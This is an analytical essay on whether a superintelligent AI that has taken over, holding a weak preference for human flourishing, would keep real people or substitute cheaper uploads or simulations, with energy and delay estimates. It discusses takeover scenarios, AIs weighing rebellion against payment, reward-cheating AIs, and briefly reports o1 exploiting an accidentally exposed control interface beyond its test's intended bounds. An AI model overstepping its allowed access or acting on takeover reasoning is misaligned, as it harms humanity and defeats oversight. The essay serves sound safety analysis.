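*U₁* is the AI's main goal, such as the number of paperclips it makes. *U₂* is a second preference with a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* sets how much the second preference counts. An AI with this function would give up a share of up to *γ*/(1 + *γ*) of its resources to satisfy the second preference completely, however many resources it had and even if paperclips had no diminishing returns. Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser with 10¹¹ galaxies and a *γ* of 0.1, and says it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to raise *U₂* by one percentage point. By his own formula the figure should be 10⁸, which is still an enormous amount to give up for a side interest. Bostrom was suggesting a function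 that programmers might deliberately build into an AI, not predicting what training would produce.

Developers might also train AIs to have diminishing returns from resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AIs that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that misaligned AIs would prefer modest payments to a risky rebellion. If such an AI took over anyway and kept these preferences, it would probably mind less about losing the last billionth of its resources.

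The commenter who liked peaches also objected that, if small motivations count, an AI may have plenty of small motivations about the Earth that would be bad for us. It might want to rebuild the planet to maximise economic growth, obedience to the law, or rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt answered that keeping humans alive would take few resources, even if the AI destroyed the Earth. This is right about satiable preferences, which can usually coexist in one mind as long as each takes few resources to satisfy. But we would survive only because the AI found an arrangement for us that uses fewer resources than the world we live in, and an AI that does this has no obvious reason to stop at shelters rather than choose something that uses even less.

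### Resource-satiable values

The idea that some values need only a tiny share of vast resources is usually good news. In 2014, Bostrom called such values "resource-satiable", citing an earlier manuscript by Carl Shulman, and argued that even a weak motivation to satisfy them would achieve a lot. He was looking for a fallback in case nobody could work out how to give an AI human values. He proposed making the AI want something that superintelligences elsewhere in the universe could provide using few resources, such as a particular one-megabyte file, which he called a cookie. They would trade cookies for influence over our AI, and some might use that influence to help us. Bostrom supposed that only 1% of the gains from this trade went to the other AIs, that 1% of those AIs had any human-friendly values, and that such values made up 1% of their decision power. A thousand galaxies would still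 be set aside for us, or a hundred if we correct his arithmetic. Either would be ample if our wants were resource-satiable.

This argument is about satiable human wants, while the cheap-substitute argument is about a satiable preference in the AI. If human wants are satiable, an AI can give us everything we want with few resources. If the AI's preference about humans is satiable, the AI can stop as soon as it has met that preference, and it might meet it with something other than real people. Bostrom's paper has a small example of the danger. He imagines that we value duck-like things but cannot decide whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one, and suggests giving the AI a utility function that rewards both. The AI might devise a structure that did both quite efficiently, though a footnote adds that there would probably be no ducks.

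Bostrom and colleagues later based a policy principle on resource-satiability. They argue that if superintelligence makes the world extremely rich, whether the powerful are generous at all will matter more than how generous they are. A very rich state might be able to give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life by spending 0.1% of its GDP. They want a future with "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is a mathematical symbol for a very small quantity), in which a wide range of values get the tiny fraction of resources needed to satisfy them.

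Their example is a social planner who cares mostly about giving consumers cheap meat and a tiny bit about animal welfare. In a poor economy the planner allows factory farming. In a rich enough economy the planner discourages it, however slight the concern for animals. The example works because extra wealth does less and less to satisfy consumers. An AI that could always use another galaxy would never reach the point where a slight concern changes its decision.

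Even when the planner's slight concern prevails, it need not do much for cows. Bostrom and colleagues mention in a footnote that bioengineered meat substitutes could remove the conflict between consumers and animals. There would then be little reason to keep cattle. Their policy proposals avoid the same problem for humans by separately requiring that everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence share in the benefits, as compensation for the risk it exposed them to. Because that requirement is about particular people, an AI could not meet it by creating new ones.

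### Satisfying AIs cheaply

Developers could apply the same reasoning to the AIs they train. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs nearly everything they want that takes little to provide, as long as developers do not catch them undermining human control and the policy does not make them much less useful or more ambitious. The post compares such wants to hunger, which is not a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most societies try to make sure that people can eat without stealing.

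Suppose an AI has learned to want high reward, the score that developers use in training, and might normally cheat to get it. Under the proposal, developers give it a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless they catch it subverting them, plus a small bonus for good work. They use the reward to compute an update to the model, as they would in training, but never deploy the updated version. This satisfies the AI if it only wants the update to happen.

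To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI real choices. They might look for a payment that it values as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a neutral outcome otherwise. Once it receives that payment reliably, rebelling to get the same cheap thing makes sense only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. An AI that is 90% confident they will would need a chance of success above about 89%.

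Redwood Research acknowledges that the policy has limits. An AI that was 90% interested in cheap things and 10% in gaining power might, once it had the cheap things, act almost entirely on its interest in power. It might also work less hard. And the policy would not hold back AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, which are the only AIs the cheap-substitute argument applies to.

The biggest obstacle at present is finding out what an AI wants. When the post's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for doing the task well. It declined to choose in the other.

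Developers also have to know exactly what a preference is for, because one that takes few resources to satisfy can sound almost the same as one that takes many. An AI that wants reward for its own sake may be content with an update that nobody will ever use. But if it wants reward because rewarded behaviour will shape the models that do important work, the same update is worthless to it, and it would not accept the substitute.

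## What a body, an upload and a miniature human would cost

Premise 3, that keeping embodied humans is not the least resource-intensive way to satisfy the preference, looks safe if uploads would take only a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth, as Greenblatt guesses. But a lot depends on whether keeping a person means sustaining only a body or preserving the whole planet. A living body needs about as much power as an old light bulb, while preserving the planet takes more than a hundred thousand times as much per person. Estimates for an upload range from far below the figure for a body to far above the figure for the planet.

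### Bodies, farms and planets

A human body gets about 100 watts from food, and the brain uses about 20 of them. Anders Sandberg uses the 20-watt figure in *Energetics of the brain and AI* to work out how efficient brains are.

Growing a person's food takes much more power than the 100 watts the food supplies. Plants capture about 3% of the sunlight they receive, according to an essay by Sandberg reproduced on the blog New Nostradamus of the North (2012). Supplying 100 watts of food therefore takes at least 100 ÷ 0.03, or about 3,300 watts of sunlight, even if people eat every part of the plant. If a tenth of the captured energy reached the plate, it would take about 33,000 watts. Someone who ate only meat would need about 110,000 watts if the animals turned 3% of the energy in whole plants into meat.

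Heating, transport and manufacturing add to this. Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts for all of humanity comes to 1,500 watts for each of eight billion people. Sandberg quotes the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who puts humanity's consumption within a factor of two of 10 trillion watts, so the average could be as high as 2,500 watts.

An AI that preserved the Earth would also have to leave us the sunlight that warms the oceans and drives the weather. The planet receives about 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly 12 million watts per person. Hardly any of this passes through a human body, so an AI that cared only about the people could save nearly all of it by moving them indoors. If it made food chemically and turned a quarter of the electricity used into food energy (a guess), each person would need 400 watts for food, plus some for air, water and warmth.

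### Smaller people

Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012), in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, asked whether people might volunteer to have smaller children to reduce emissions, for example by selecting embryos or using hormones to stop growth early. They calculated that making the average American 15 cm shorter would reduce body mass by 23% for men and 25% for women, and metabolic rate by 15% and 18%. Someone who uses 100 watts would use 82 to 85 watts instead. This is a small saving for an AI trying to satisfy its preference with the fewest resources.

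A miniature human would save more. Nautilus describes a campaign by a man named Hendriks for humans to be 50 cm tall. If a person of 175 cm and 70 kg shrank to that height and kept the same proportions, their mass would fall with the cube of their height, to 70 × (50/175)³, or about 1.6 kg. Under Kleiber's law, a rule of thumb from biology, an animal's metabolic rate rises with the ¾ power of its mass. If the full-size person uses about 100 watts, the miniature one would need about 100 × (1.6/70)^¾, or 6 watts.

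Liao objected that people this small would be eaten by cats. An AI could presumably protect them, but the size of the brain would still be a problem. An adult brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kg, nearly as much as the whole miniature person, and uses more than three times that person's total energy supply. A brain that shrank in proportion would weigh about 30 grams, roughly as much as a cat's. If the AI kept ordinary human brains, each would need 20 watts even without the rest of the body. So unless the AI could redesign neurons, a miniature human would either save only a modest amount of resources or have a very different kind of mind.

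### How much computation a brain needs

An upload's power use is the number of calculations it needs each second, divided by the number a computer can do with one joule of energy. Researchers usually measure these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fixed number of digits.

The best-known estimates of the computing power needed to run an upload come from a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that these estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second for one human brain. Almost all of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much detail an upload has to include. If it is enough to track when neurons fire and how strongly they are connected, the roadmap's figure is 10¹⁸. An upload that also tracked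 voltages along each neuron's branches would have to update about 10¹⁵ segments 10⁴ times a second, which comes to 10²² at 10³ operations per update. Adding the cell's metabolism raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell raises it to 10³⁰.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and arrived at much lower numbers. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. But he was estimating the computation needed to do tasks as well as a brain does. That suits a simulated human, which need not resemble anyone in particular. An upload also has to keep one person's memories and temperament, and nobody knows how much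 extra computation that takes.

Krauss, by contrast, argued that a computer to match the human mind would need 10 trillion watts. Sandberg calculated that this implied about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second with typical computers of the time, more than most estimates. He added that you can get any energy figure you want by choosing how many operations to assume.

### Uploads on today's computers

In June 2026 the most energy-efficient supercomputer, KAIROS in Toulouse, performed 73 billion FLOP per joule, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It was nearly 200 times as efficient as the 2008 machine in Sandberg's essay. The test requires high-precision arithmetic, but Zanichelli and colleagues assume that a brain emulation could run on 16-bit numbers.

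The American supercomputer El Capitan gives an idea of how much mixed precision helps. It performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second at 61 billion per joule, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), so it draws about 30 megawatts. With mixed precision it reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, as IT-Online reports. If its power draw is the same, it then performs about 560 billion operations per joule.

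At that rate, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take 1,800 watts. This is 18 times the 100 watts a body gets from food, but less than the power of the sunlight needed to grow that food. The roadmap's 10¹⁸ would take 1.8 megawatts, and 10²² would take 18 gigawatts, the output of a dozen or more large nuclear reactors. To use less power than a body, an upload on today's computers would have to run on fewer than about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

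Uploads look far more efficient when the alternative is keeping Earth intact. If an upload used a thousandth of one person's share of the planet's sunlight, as Greenblatt's guesses suggest, it would use about 12,000 watts, enough for present hardware to run 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. So even with our computers, an AI might use less energy by running uploads than by preserving the whole planet. If the alternative were keeping people in shelters, it might well keep the people.

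Real simulations use far more power than these estimates, because moving data between chips takes time and energy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion connections. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. If each processor drew about 300 watts, the machine used 4.2 megawatts, and each second of simulated activity took 270 to 500 megajoules. Running at normal speed would therefore have taken 270 to 500 megawatts, over a hundred times the 1.8 megawatts calculated above for a similar level of detail. The simulation didn't reproduce any particular person's mind, because Lu and colleagues inferred the connections from brain scans too coarse to show individual cells.

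### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody can yet say which level of detail is right, because nobody has faithfully emulated even a small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its nervous system about ten times. Their models reproduce some of its simple behaviours, but researchers have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of a female brain and a male central nervous system for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models built from the fly's wiring correctly predict how some of its circuits control feeding and grooming. Researchers have recorded activity across about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and are still checking its wiring.

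Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check them. The largest comparable human sample is 0.00007% of a brain. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation will eventually happen but is probably a few decades away.

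A superintelligence might upload people much sooner, but it would still have to scan each person. Present scanning methods work only on dead tissue cut into very thin slices, so using them to upload living people would kill them. The AI could simulate invented humans without scanning anyone. If its preference did not distinguish between invented people and copies of real ones, it would have a reason to simulate only invented people.

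### The limits of physics

Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary 16-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 16 bits and needs at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The limit is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, nearly 40 million times as many as El Capitan achieves.

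| What the upload includes | FLOP per second | Watts on today's computers | Watts at Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match human abilities (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1,800 | 0.00005 |
| Firing and connections | 10¹⁸ | 1.8 million | 0.05 |
| Voltages along each neuron | 10²² | 18 billion | 500 |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 18 trillion | 500,000 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50 billion |

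With ideal hardware, an upload running on fewer than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second would need less power than a 100-watt body. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that matching human abilities would take less computation than that. But if an upload had to include the voltages along each neuron, it would need five times as much power as the body, or 5,000 times as much if it also had to include metabolism. In those cases, premise 3 would fail for uploads of people in shelters unless the AI could get around Landauer's bound or leave out some of the detail.

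Sandberg's estimate of the power an upload would need is too low by his own figures. He takes 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP per second as his middle range and imagines a future technology that does 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which he says would bring an upload down to 200 to 2,000 watts. Dividing the FLOP range by that efficiency gives 1,000 to 1,000,000 watts.

An AI has ways around the bound. Heat loss per erased bit falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could in principle use a hundredth as much energy as one at room temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool could do 10³⁰ times more computation. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could go below the bound even at room temperature, although correcting errors would still take some energy.

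If reversible computing works well enough, mass may be a better measure than power of the resources needed to support a person. *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced computers would need energy mainly in the form of matter to build them from, and much less to run them. A body weighs about 70 kg, and its air, food and living space weigh much more, but nobody knows how little matter an upload could run on.

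### Cheaper digital people

An AI may be able to simulate a brain without much of its biological detail. Sandberg notes that a standard model of a neuron's electrical activity takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model that may reproduce the right behaviour takes 13. Chips designed for the purpose might save another factor of ten to a hundred. He also mentions research on a simple model neuron that loses only about one bit of information each time it fires. At 10¹¹ firings per second across the brain, Landauer's bound for that loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. This is an extreme lower limit, since it assumes that nothing else in the brain has to be computed irreversibly.

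Simulating a human at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP per second, would take about 18 watts on present computers, slightly less than a living brain uses. A language model that only talked like a person could use less. It does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a model with 100 billion active parameters producing ten tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or about 4 watts.

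Zanichelli and colleagues explain what would be missing by imagining a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would most likely make one up. Their own estimates for running brain models leave out something important too. None of the models includes the lasting changes in connections that let a brain form new memories. An AI whose description of flourishing included growing up, learning or remembering one's friends would have to pay for those as well. (Whether any of these beings would be conscious is a separate matter.)

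An AI could also run its uploads slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, an upload needs a thousandth of the power but takes a thousand years to live through one year. This would help an AI that counted how many people existed, but not one that counted years of life, because each year lived would still take the same energy.

A paused upload, held only as data, is at the far end of this scale. The web summary of the same study, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the working memory for a human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes). On 30-terabyte hard drives weighing 0.7 kg each, this would weigh 23 to 70 kg, up to about the weight of the person. While in storage, the drives need power only for occasional error checks. A paused person is not flourishing, so this would satisfy only a preference for something less, such as that humanity should not be lost for good.

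### Populations around a star

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compares how many biological and emulated humans could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. Bostrom assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around each star, it could hold 10²³ of them. For emulated people, he assumed that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a mind needs 10¹⁷. That makes 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in all, or 10¹⁵ for every biological human.

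This ratio is so large mainly because Bostrom's biological people number only about as many as a planet could hold, so most of their star's light goes to waste. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If Bostrom's star is like the Sun, each biological human gets 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while each emulated mind gets 38 watts, more than a third of what a body gets from food. If an AI instead used all the light to grow food, at 3,300 watts per person, about 10²³ people could live around each star. Emulated minds would then outnumber them by only about 90 to one, but an AI that wanted as many people as possible would still choose emulations unless it counted each one as less than a ninetieth of a person.

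### Watts per person

| Arrangement | Watts per person | How solid the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Person on an intact Earth | 12 million | Solid |
| Plant food grown in sunlight | 3,300–33,000 | Rough; depends on crops and waste |
| Modern way of life, world average | 1,500–2,500 | Solid |
| Living body, food energy only | 100 | Solid |
| Body 15 cm shorter | 82–85 | Fairly solid |
| Living brain alone | 20 | Solid as a measure of the brain's use; leaves out life support |
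| Body 50 cm tall with a brain to match | 6 | Extrapolated from other animals |
| Upload on today's computers, up to voltage detail | 1,800 to 18 billion | Computer efficiency solid, computation needed unknown |
| Upload at Landauer's bound, same detail | 0.00005–500 | Physics solid, computation needed unknown |
| Coarse simulated human on today's computers | 4–18 | Guesswork |
| Paused upload | Nearly 0 | Solid, if anyone can make an upload |

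## The reply that real humans already cost almost nothing

Substitutes may use fewer resources than embodied humans, but keeping us would take so little of what an AI has that the saving might not matter to it. Even leaving the whole Earth intact, the option that uses the most resources, would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI will eventually have. Whether this answers the cheap-substitute argument depends on what the AI would lose by keeping us and what it would gain by not keeping us.

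### Sunlight

The Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives the share as about 4.5 parts in ten billion. To check this, compare the Earth's disc, which has a radius of 6.4 million metres, with a sphere around the Sun that has a radius of 150 billion metres:

π(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

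If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, a gap of this size would keep the Earth lit, but only if the gap followed the planet around its orbit. A fixed gap would have to be a band around the whole swarm, as wide as the Earth looks from the Sun. It would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm, nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. For everyone on the daylight side to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the moving gap would have to cover about 14 parts in a million of the swarm, and the fixed band about 0.7%. But most of the light escaping through these gaps would miss the Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors further out.

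Heat is harder to deal with, because the collectors would give off infrared. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if the sphere lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would warm. With the silicon available in the solar system, a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is could produce 4% of the Sun's power while warming the Earth by less than 3 °C. An AI that wanted much more power might have to make the Earth uninhabitable to get it, unless it could direct the heat elsewhere.

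Even the whole Sun is a tiny part of the reachable resources. A commenter made this point under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong forum's copy of Yudkowsky's essay. By Ord's figures, the Sun produces about 10⁻²⁰ of all the starlight within reach, and the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that total. An AI that expected to collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us the Sun.

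### Delay

The AI would lose much more from delay. If it stops to build shelters, or slows its factories to avoid boiling the oceans, it will set out for other galaxies later, when fewer are within reach. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so a year's delay would lose the AI about that fraction of the resources it could otherwise reach.

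| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| Two days | 1 trillionth |
| A month | 17 trillionths |
| A year | 200 trillionths |
| Three years | 600 trillionths |
| Five years | 1 billionth |

Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth, from his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, corresponds to delays of five years to two days. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He finds the views of Soares and Yudkowsky's institute implausible, but thought they would suggest a delay of hours or days.

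These shares depend little on how fast the AI can travel. Ord finds that a given delay loses about the same proportion of reachable galaxies at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

A patient AI that wants the whole reachable universe would lose about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as much by setting out a month late as by leaving the Earth its sunlight. It would lose as much by setting out two thousandths of a second late as by giving humanity the Sun for good. Whether a person needs 100 watts or 12 million therefore hardly matters to such an AI compared with how long it has to wait for us before setting out.

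Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by as much. He was writing about human civilisation, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI. If it needed another month to test its probes anyway, it could move people into shelters during that month without delaying the launch further.

### Bodies, uploads and stored copies

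Greenblatt has described how an AI might keep the delay short. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then finish expanding. To preserve the Earth as well, it would have to do more of its early growth in space, perhaps starting from the Moon and Mercury. He expects this to add less than three years, and probably less than one.

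| What the AI keeps | What slows it down | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Growing mainly in space | Probably less than a billionth |
| People in shelters | Building shelters and moving people in | Probably less than 17 trillionths |
| Uploads of living people | Finding and scanning people | Around a trillionth, perhaps less |
| Simulated humans | Nothing, since the AI can make them later | Almost nothing |

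The first three rows follow Greenblatt's guesses, but he has also said that uploads might need almost as many resources as bodies. He put the difference at anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand. A commenter on his notes found even a thousand implausibly low, arguing that storing people on ice, without ever running them, would take far fewer resources than keeping them and their descendants alive indefinitely.

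Greenblatt replied that most of the AI's loss would come at the start whether it sheltered people or scanned them, because either way it would have to reach them before its factories killed them. He thought the two delays would be comparable. After that, even giving humans a star would take a negligible share of the AI's resources. The commenter came to think that the initial slowdown was the main question, but pointed out that losing a small fraction of resources could still mean losing many galaxies.

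The same commenter had another doubt, which applies regardless of exactly how many resources it takes to keep humans alive. An AI could be slightly nice in many different ways, and very few of them involve keeping people fully alive in something like their present form. Anyone who would use extra resources to have people alive rather than stored probably also cares how well they live, and some people might prefer a comfortable simulation to a bare shelter. Greenblatt disagreed. He thought it would be quite natural for a nice AI to avoid uploading people who regarded uploading as death, and that doing so would take few extra resources.

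Another participant in the debate thought that, for an AI with so many galaxies, keeping living bodies would take effectively no more resources than storing copies. If the AI cared enough to save our brain scans, it should therefore care enough to keep us physically alive, especially if we made it clear that we wanted this.

A difference in resources can be tiny compared with what the universe contains and still settle a choice between two things that the AI values equally. If you need a bag of sugar and the shop has identical bags for 99p and £1, you take the cheaper one, however rich you are. A rule about consent would make the two options unequal, but an AI could want human flourishing without having such a rule.

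Simulated humans also have an advantage that uploads lack. An AI could invent them at any time from records it already had, so it would not have to wait for anyone. Replacing us with them would therefore save the AI nearly everything it would lose by keeping us, which is a month's or a year's delay.

### Whether an AI would bother to save so little

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault and the $77 is about how people treat small sums, and his critics answered it with facts about Arnault's giving. According to a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. This is about 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times $77. Someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

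Another commenter suggested a fairer comparison. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and built it into one that makes $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. The commenter thought the real Arnault would probably agree, though a superintelligence might not.

Charity is a poor model for the reply, however, because donors look for good value. An earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument used Bill Gates, who gives away a lot of money but would not give it to you, because he has his own purposes for it. A donor who wants to feed hungry people will look for those he can feed most cheaply, and an AI that wanted human flourishing would likewise look for the kind that takes the fewest resources. The pension example avoids this problem only because Arnault owes something to you in particular.

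Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. One commenter imagined a future AI refusing to spare the Earth because countless earlier AIs would then want an Earth too. These points are convincing about an AI with no special interest in humans, but an AI with a weak preference for human flourishing has already singled out humans, or something like them.

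Christiano compares an AI to whole societies rather than to one billionaire. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that matter in their culture but that they are fairly sure do not exist. This is good evidence that intelligent beings can care about many things enough to spend a trillionth of their resources on each, but it doesn't show that they would pay for the real thing when a substitute satisfied them equally well.

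The cheap-substitute argument also depends on the AI noticing the saving and acting on it. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs to be tenacious. He describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, in which the model had to break into a server and retrieve hidden text, but the server had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the text.

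A commenter offered a counterexample called HexHex, an AI that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it to win, and once a win was assured, it often took longer than necessary to finish. When they penalised slow wins, it either remained slow or played worse. This is weak evidence that an AI would ignore a month's delay, because speed was not part of HexHex's original goal, whereas an AI whose goal is to acquire galaxies loses some of them every day it waits. HexHex does show that adding a small second goal to a dominant one can be hard. But if this is true of weak preferences in general, the AI may not end up with a weak preference for human flourishing either.

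### The cost of planning around people

Sparing humans may burden an AI with more than lost sunlight and delay. One critic of the idea that AIs would be slightly nice argued that the main burden would be computation. An AI that spares humans has to include them in all its later plans, and the better we do, the more it has to model. Problems with more parties and constraints are harder to solve, so keeping humans around would rule out many shortcuts. The critic thought that just working out how much sunlight to leave us might take computation worth more than the sunlight.

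Carl Shulman's comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* answers much of the worry that surviving humans could cause trouble, for example by building a rival superintelligence. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and have them look after our habitat too, without using much energy compared with what our bodies use. Most of the AI's plans, for most of the universe, would not involve us. Even if guarding us and planning around us took a thousand times the power all our bodies use, that would be only about 2 × 10⁻³² of the starlight within reach.

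The objection is more convincing for the early days, when people would be everywhere and the AI would have much less computing power. But the result would be a longer delay, and a patient AI would lose only another 200 trillionths for each extra year. Simulated humans would also take some planning, although an AI could presumably keep them in a computer where nothing they did affected anything else.

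### Impatience, races and neglect

All these figures depend on the AI being patient. Greenblatt accepts that a very small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough if the AI cared much more about the near future than the far future. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a year's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped for by 1%, which is 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. A month's delay would reduce it by about 0.08%, so the AI would wait that long for us only if human flourishing was worth nearly a thousandth of its resources to it.

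Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. Impatience might also help us if the AI wanted human flourishing soon, since we already exist and stand-ins would have to be made. How much it helps depends on how long that would take.

A race between AIs could make an AI lose just as much by delaying. Christiano explains that moving a few days faster gains a society of AIs hardly any resources overall, but can gain one AI a much larger share of them. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it falls about 6% behind the other and loses about 3% of its share. If they double every month, it loses a third of its share. A preference worth a millionth of the AI's resources could not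 justify either loss.

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Several AIs might also agree to pause together so that none fell behind. But somebody would have to propose it, and one commenter suggested that AIs might divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

An AI that is in a race or is impatient has more reason to use substitutes for real people. Real people have to be kept alive while the AI is in a hurry, but it can make simulated humans afterwards. An AI that would have kept us alive under less time pressure might therefore let us die and satisfy its preference later.

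Even an AI in no hurry might never act on such a small priority, and expanding industry would kill us unless the AI took steps to prevent that.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have a small motive to keep humans alive, and around a 20% chance that impatience, races, neglect or similar problems would defeat it. That leaves a 70% chance that the motive both exists and suffices. Because the motive is to keep humans alive, the 20% does not include the chance that an AI would be satisfied by something else. He also guessed, with little confidence, that about 60% of the case for such a motive comes from trade and only 40% from the AI's own values. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of our chances under an AI that merely wants human flourishing.

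### When low cost is enough

For a patient AI with no rivals, the choice rule sets the margin that real humans need at the cost of delay divided by *W*, because simulated humans would cost almost nothing.

| What complete satisfaction is worth to the AI (*W*) | Margin needed for a month's delay, in percentage points | Margin needed for a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| a thousandth of its resources | 0.0000017 | 0.00002 |
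| a millionth | 0.0017 | 0.02 |
| a hundred-millionth | 0.17 | 2 |
| a billionth | 1.7 | 20 |
| a ten-billionth | 17 | more than 100, so they cannot win |
| a hundred-billionth | more than 100, so they cannot win | more than 100, so they cannot win |

An AI that gave human flourishing a weight of one millionth would wait a year for us if it thought there was more than one chance in 5,000 that simulated humans did not count as human. It might easily have that much doubt, since nobody will have given it an exact definition of "human". If real humans were better than simulated ones by one percentage point, a weight of about two billionths would justify a month's delay, and 20 billionths would justify a year's.

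Above roughly that strength, low cost is a good answer to the cost version of the argument, as long as the preference is satiable and the AI considers real humans even slightly better than stand-ins. If it considered them exactly equal, stand-ins would be the better choice however strong the preference was, and we could only hope that the AI wouldn't bother to save 17 trillionths of its resources. But an exact tie would be a coincidence. The AI is more likely to rank one at least slightly above the other, and delay would use up so little of its resources that even a slight difference would decide its choice.

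The difference could also favour the stand-ins, as in the value version, and then it doesn't help that keeping real humans takes few resources. The AI would have no reason to keep us alongside the stand-ins, because once improved humans had fully satisfied its preference, the originals would add nothing and would still delay it by a month. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* described an extreme case, an AI that prefers a world with one more happy human in it, other things being equal, but really wants a particular computation that human brains perform. If it were free to do so, this AI would fill the world with chips that imitate part of a brain.

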